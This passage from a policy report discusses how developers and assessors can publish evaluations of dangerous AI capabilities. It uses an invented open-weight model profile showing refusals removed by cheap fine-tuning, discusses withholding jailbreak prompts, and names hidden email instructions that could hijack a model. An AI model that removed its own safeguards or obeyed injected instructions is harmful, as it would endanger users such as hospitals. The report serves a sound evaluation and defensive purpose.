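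A developer can meet most of these requirements without revealing anything dangerous. It can state how many questions the test has, what form the answers take and who wrote the marking guide. It can also identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were on, and give the score with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. If possible, the developer should say in advance which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability. For example, a model that fails an easy test probably lacks the skill, but one that passes may still be unable to help with the real task.

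The difficult criterion requires the report to include at least one sample question and answer. McCaslin and colleagues let the developer black out the dangerous parts, provided that readers can still see how complex the task is. In their invented example, they hide the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but state how many steps they removed, roughly how many words these took up, and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can tell that the test demands a long technical answer and that the sample is of about average difficulty, without learning how to carry out the procedure.

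Some details can't appear even in this form, such as the methods that testers used to get past a model's safeguards. The developer may leave these out without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms this in the published report. This is stricter than California's redaction rule, which requires no independent check. Sharing the details may not add much work, since several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025).

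Under the standard, McCaslin and colleagues judge only how well a developer reports its tests, so a badly designed test could earn full marks if the developer described it honestly. They stress that a good grade doesn't mean a model is safe. The value of the independent body's confirmation also depends on its expertise and its freedom to disagree.

What a developer does publish also carries some risk. Developers must describe the kind of attacker they are worried about and the abilities that would help that attacker. If a developer explained too precisely which step defeats most beginners, it would create an attention hazard even without publishing any instructions. McCaslin and colleagues asked biosecurity experts to look for such problems, changed or dropped the criteria the experts flagged, and told developers to use their own judgement about cases the standard doesn't mention.

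### A rule for four details

An assessor can turn these arguments into three questions about each detail:

- Who could do harm with this detail that they couldn't easily have done without it?
- What could a defender do with it?
- Would a less specific version be just as useful to the defender?

If few people could do more harm with a detail than without it, the assessor should publish it. If more people could, but a less specific version would still be useful to defenders, the assessor should publish that version. Otherwise, the assessor should withhold the detail, say that something is missing and why, and show the detail to an independent body that can confirm the published description is fair.

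The table applies the rule to an assessment of an open-weight model's ability to help with hacking or biological weapons.

| Detail | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Some help in choosing a model | A reason to avoid the model or strengthen defences | The score, its uncertainty, the model version and the safeguards in use |
| Task description | Little, if it is general | An understanding of what the score measures | The type of task, its difficulty and the number of questions |
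| Test items | Possibly dangerous questions and answers | A chance for experts to find mistakes | One harmless or redacted sample; the full set goes to an independent body |
| Successful prompts | A method that works on every downloaded copy | Very little, except for people who build safeguards | The success rate and the effort needed; the wording goes only to people who can act on it |

The overall score is the easiest to justify publishing, particularly for hacking, where the hospital can respond. Publication is harder to justify when the score would reveal that one downloadable model gives far more help with biological weapons than any other. Keeping that secret permanently would leave governments and the public unaware of a serious danger. A short delay could be worthwhile if it gave sites such as Hugging Face time to remove the model, which would at least hinder casual misusers. Banning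 rankings, as the chemical-plant rule does, would achieve little here because anyone could copy 20 published scores into a table within minutes.

A task description can be too specific to publish safely. "The model answered questions about laboratory problems" is safe and gives readers a rough idea of what the testers measured, but naming the organism and the problem could create an idea hazard. Assessments can usually describe hacking tests in more detail, especially if the tests use flaws that software makers have already fixed.

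Retiring a test question removes the worry that developers will train on it, but its content may still be dangerous. Testers could safely release a retired question about a flaw that everyone has patched, whereas one about making a weapon could be as dangerous as when it was new.

Whether testers should publish a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards depends on whether the model's weights are public. If the model is closed, testers can publish the wording once the developer has blocked the prompt, as security researchers do with software flaws. The developer of an open-weight model can't block the prompt on copies that others have downloaded, so testers should not publish the wording. They should still warn the developer, which can improve its next model, and companies that make filters, which can block the prompt for customers such as hospitals.

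Some of these decisions will prove too strict, or become so as circumstances change. Congress anticipated this for the chemical plants and required the president to reconsider the rules within six years. AI assessors would need to reconsider their decisions much sooner. If the testers of a model withheld a hacking score while hospitals updated their software, they could set a date for publishing it.

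## The contents of a public risk profile, item by item

The templates from Credo AI and NIST list harms that a profiler should consider, but the hospital also needs evidence about the particular model it wants to install. The table lists nine items that provide this evidence and, for each, a mistake the hospital could make without it.

| Item | What to include | What the hospital could get wrong without it |
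|---|---|---|
| Exact version and origin | Name, release date, file hash, any compression, and any earlier model the developer built on | It could apply good results to a different file |
| Intended and foreseeable uses | What the developer wants people to do with the model, and what they are likely to do anyway | It could use a letter-writing model for treatment advice |
| Capability results with uncertainty | Scores, number of attempts, settings and margin of error | It could choose a model because of a chance difference |
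| Comparison with available models | Results on the same tests for models that people can already use | It could find an ordinary score alarming, or an alarming one ordinary |
| Safeguards as shipped and after modification | Refusals before and after further training, and any filters | It could rely on refusals that disappear when it adapts the model |
| Who tested, and with what access | The testers, who paid them, and whether they had the weights | It could mistake the developer's own figures for independent ones |
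| What was not tested | Important risks, languages and uses with no results | It could mistake a missing result for a good one |
| What was withheld, and why | A description of each missing detail and the reason | It could assume that nothing is missing |
| Date and conditions for revision | When the tests took place, and what would make them out of date | It could rely on results that a new attack has overturned |

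Public sources give different release dates for GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that CAISI assessed in July 2026. CAISI says that Z.ai released it as an open-weight model on 16 June. Vals AI's *GLM 5.2*, a page of test results from an independent benchmarking company, gives 13 June. The two dates might refer to different kinds of access, or one might be a mistake. A file hash would help readers check whether two testers had used the same model.

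Vals AI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 65.02% ± 1.42 on its main index and lists the settings, including maximum reasoning effort. That is more useful than a bare percentage, but a profile should state what "±" means. If 1.42 is a standard error, the 95% range is about 62.2% to 67.8%, but if it is the 95% margin, the range is only 63.6% to 66.4%.

Vals AI lists Zhipu, another name for Z.ai, as the default provider, so its results appear to describe the developer's own online service. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own systems for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. That is closer to the hospital's plan, but the tests covered only hacking.

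Nvidia's model card for GLM-5.2 marks the size of the training data, and how Z.ai collected and labelled it, as "Undisclosed". A reader can't tell from that label whether Z.ai refused to provide the information or nobody asked for it.

### A profile of an invented model

The table below is a short profile of Plover 2, an invented open-weight model. Its developer, Example AI, and all the results are also invented.

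| Item | Entry for Plover 2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Version and origin | Plover 2, uncompressed, which Example AI released on 2 November 2026. Example AI built it by training Plover 1 further. The file hash is on its website. |
| Uses | Intended: summarising and drafting English text. Foreseeable: treatment advice, sorting email, writing attacks on software. |
| Capability results | Gave a wrong dose in 12 of 1,000 summaries of patient notes (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 2.1%). Solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks that did not mention a criminal purpose (22% to 40%). |
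| Comparisons | Hacking: the best model already available to download solved 15 tasks. The best closed model solved 60 with its filters off and 4 with them on. Wrong doses: 3 in 1,000 for another downloadable model, 30 in 1,000 for staff working without AI. |
| Safeguards | Refused 96 of 100 malicious requests as shipped, 81 after harmless training on discharge letters, and 3 after training to remove refusals, which cost $400. After that removal it still solved 30 hacking tasks. No filters come with the weights. |
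| Testers and access | A university laboratory ran the weights on its own servers. Example AI paid for the computing and corrected one setting in the draft, but could not block publication. |
| Not tested | Other languages, leaks of patient data, instructions hidden in emails, help with biological weapons. |
| Withheld | The hacking tasks and the method of removing refusals, because attackers could use them. A government institute has seen both and confirms that this description is fair. |
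| Date and revision | Tests ran from 5 to 20 November 2026. The laboratory will revise the profile if Example AI changes the model or someone reports a serious flaw, and by 20 May 2027 in any case. |

If the hospital produces 200 summaries a day, it should expect two or three with a wrong dose, so someone has to check every dose against the original notes. The profile gives the hospital no basis for letting Plover 2 sort incoming email, because nobody has tested whether hidden instructions can hijack it. The hospital could run that test itself or limit the model to summaries.

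The profile follows the rule for withholding in the previous section by giving the cost and effect of removing refusals but not the method.

### How the comparison changes the conclusion

Plover 2 solved 30 hacking tasks, which could support any of these three headlines:

| Comparison | Tasks solved by the other model | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Best downloadable model | 15 | New model doubles the hacking ability that anyone can download |
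| Best closed model, filters off | 60 | New model is only half as good at hacking as the leader |
| Best closed model, filters on | 4 | New model solves over seven times as many hacking tasks as the leading public service |

All three comparisons are accurate. The first is the fairest for marginal risk unless attackers can easily get past the closed model's filters. If they can, they already have a model that solves up to 60 tasks, and Plover 2 adds little except privacy and perhaps a lower price.

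Politicians could also choose which of CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 to emphasise. CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Politicians who wanted to restrict open weights could quote the first judgement, and those who didn't could quote the second.

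The comparison also affects which model the hospital should choose. Plover 2 makes fewer dose errors than staff do, which is a reason to install it, but another free model makes only a quarter as many errors as Plover 2. If Example AI wrote the profile and compared its model only with staff, every number could be correct and the hospital would still choose the wrong model. Testers can reduce this problem by deciding what to compare the model against before they see any results. They should include at least the best model that people can already download and whatever the reader would use otherwise.

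### Why refusal rates say little about open weights

Plover 2 refuses 96% of malicious requests, but its refusals can be removed for $400. Suppose that another invented model, Dunlin, refuses only 50 of the same 100 requests but can solve just 5 hacking tasks, because its developer left most material about hacking out of the training data. Once a criminal removes the refusals from both models, Plover 2 solves 30 tasks and Dunlin solves 5. A ranking by refusal rate would rate Plover 2 as safer, although its release gives criminals more help.

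Dunlin's advantage would disappear if an attacker could cheaply teach the model what its developer left out. Testers should therefore try this and report the cost and the new score. The best result an attacker can get by modifying the model is a better guide to the danger of releasing its weights than the number of requests the original model refuses.

Refusal rates still matter for ordinary users, such as a distressed patient who asks a chatbot on the hospital's website for self-harm instructions. The most useful figure in the profile for judging this risk is the fall from 96 to 81, because the hospital also plans to train its model on discharge letters.

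### What developers disclose now

Few developers publish anything close to the Plover 2 profile. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they had published each of 100 pieces of information, mostly about their main model. Two researchers scored each item independently, and the companies could then challenge the results. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

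Companies averaged 32% on the five items about risk. Nine of the 13 listed the risks they had considered, but only four published risk test results when they released the model. Only IBM also published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Twelve companies published capability results. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies advertise good capability results but worry that risk results could be used against them in court. The worry is understandable, since one of the November 2026 lawsuits quoted Anthropic's own warning to investors.

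Among the five developers of open-weight models, IBM scored 100% on the risk items, AI21 Labs 60%, DeepSeek and Meta 20% each, and Alibaba 0%. Their average was 40%, compared with 27.5% for the eight closed developers, but it falls to 25% without IBM. The hospital therefore can't assume that a company that publishes its weights will also publish its test results.

Even IBM's disclosure would leave the hospital with questions. IBM reported seven scores, on which higher is better, and the lowest was 0.81 for leaks of personal information. The hospital cares about this risk, but IBM gave no margin of error or comparison with another company's model. The scores are also labelled as results for a Granite 3.0 model, while the index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's main model. IBM earned full marks on risk because the index measures disclosure, which is only the first step towards a usable profile.

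Companies also differ in how they explain what they withhold. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages for 27 of the 100 items. Google gave more specific reasons, which a reader can dispute. It said, for example, that combining figures on computing with other technical details could help rivals or attackers reconstruct its approach. Both companies disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for that item, which suggests that a developer can describe its security in general terms without weakening it.

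The index has several weaknesses. Of its 100 items, 55 were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged, so the drop in the average partly reflects harder questions. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose reports the researchers compiled. The models it covers date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories scored higher on average. Wan and colleagues disclose his role and don't attribute the higher scores to the Code.

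#### Promises about risk

A profile is more useful if the developer has already said how much risk it will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

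A company that adopted the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Without a measurable limit, an outsider who reads that a model solved 30 hacking tasks has nothing to compare that number with.

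The study's main weakness is that it scores promises, which companies may not keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. They also checked that commitments existed without judging their quality, so a company could earn marks for setting a threshold far too high. Their employer, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. Z.ai and Mistral don't appear in the rankings because neither had published the framework it had promised. The study also covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

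#### Grades from experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine AI companies in up to six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a C+ for risk assessment, and Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all publish open-weight models, failed in that area.

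The experts found that no company had run a trial measuring how much its main model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety tests. Developers paid some of the outside testers. OpenAI said that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. A profile that listed only "external testing" would not show what was tested, whether the testers were independent, or when they finished.

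The Future of Life Institute had to take companies' statements as true, since it couldn't verify them. Some of its indicators also have little to do with how safely a company tests a model, such as whether the company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Its evidence runs only to 3 June, 13 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, so the hospital shouldn't read Z.ai's grade as a judgement on that model.

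Concern about spreading dangerous details can't explain all the gaps in what companies publish. In a 2025 scoring sheet, the Future of Life Institute rated companies on whether they published models of how their main risks could lead to harm, with potentially dangerous information removed. Meta scored 90% and xAI 0%. Meta showed that a company can publish much of this material with redactions.

#### Information after release

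Profilers also need information about how a model is used after release, or they won't know when to revise its profile. The non-profit Partnership on AI examined 13 developers' public disclosures on this subject. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the non-profit's researchers reviewed more than 150 documents and looked at four practices, including how developers share usage information and report incidents. The group's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds uneven progress and warns that developers increasingly share information privately. If a developer reports a flaw only to a regulator, an outside profiler may leave an old, favourable result in place.

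### One rating or separate results

A hospital manager comparing ten models might prefer a single grade to ten long profiles. The best argument for a grade is that a panel of specialists will probably weigh the results against each other better than a busy manager would. Separate results also make it easier for a developer to advertise its best score and ignore the others.

Public scores may also encourage companies to disclose more. IBM's transparency score rose from 64 to 95 in a year, and Wan and colleagues say their index led some companies to publish new information about protecting model weights. But the prospect of a bad score doesn't persuade every company. Over the same year, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

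The best argument against a single rating is that a strength in one area can hide a weakness in another. If a model summarises notes perfectly but obeys every instruction hidden in an email, an average could make it look acceptable as an email agent even though it would be dangerous to use as one. A hospital could avoid this by setting a minimum for each result that matters to its planned use and rejecting any model that misses one.

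A ranking can also depend on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20% for their written commitments. They note that another assessor, AI Lab Watch, used broader evidence about safety practices and gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but a reader who saw only one would think it more certain than it is.

For its index, the Future of Life Institute lets its experts weight the indicators as they see fit and keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't recalculate a grade after removing an indicator that seems irrelevant. The index also gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 two different letter grades, a C in the main table and a C+ in the text below it. The C matches how the table rounds the other scores.

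Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection is fair for one indicator, which measures whether a company stops users from disabling safeguards through further training, because no developer of open weights can fully do that. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, and according to the index, Mistral had neither. Publishing each result separately would let readers accept Mistral's objection to the one indicator without ignoring the other results.

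On balance, an overall rating is easier to justify as a way to put pressure on companies than as a way to choose a model. A profile can still include one if it publishes the weight given to each component, so that a hospital, for example, can substitute its own.

### The model or the product built on it

Credo AI profiled products, such as GitHub Copilot, while CAISI profiled models. The case for profiling products is that patients and staff use a model only through a product, whose instructions, filters and permissions affect what can go wrong. An email assistant that can only draft replies is much safer than one that can send them, even if both use the same model. Nvidia likewise warns in its card for GLM-5.2 that anyone who builds a model into a larger system needs to do more testing with data from the intended use.

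Tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that the tools used with a model can make a large difference to how well it finds security flaws. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which systems had to find a flaw that lets someone open another person's records by changing an identifier. Such a flaw could be disastrous in a patient portal. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own specialised system scored between 53% and 61%.

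In a separate test by the company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 puzzles, while Graphistry's own tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus solved 35. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the tools, because the models also differ. That would require running one model with several sets of tools. Still, the comparisons are a good reason not to assume that a model will perform the same in a product as it does when tested on its own.

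The case for profiling the model is strongest when its weights are public. Thousands of products may use the same model, and nobody could test them all. A flaw that testers find in the model may affect many of those products. People can also build their own criminal tools around the weights, and a profile of a well-protected hospital product would show almost nothing about what these criminals could do. To estimate this, testers should give the model good tools and remove its safeguards.

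The hospital needs both kinds of profile, but they don't have to repeat each other. The model's developer or an outside tester could publish the model profile. A company that sells the hospital a finished product could cite the exact model version in that profile and add its own test results for patient notes, hidden instructions in emails, and the filters and permissions it has set. If the hospital builds the system, it will have to run those extra tests itself and repeat them whenever it retrains the model or gives it access to something new.
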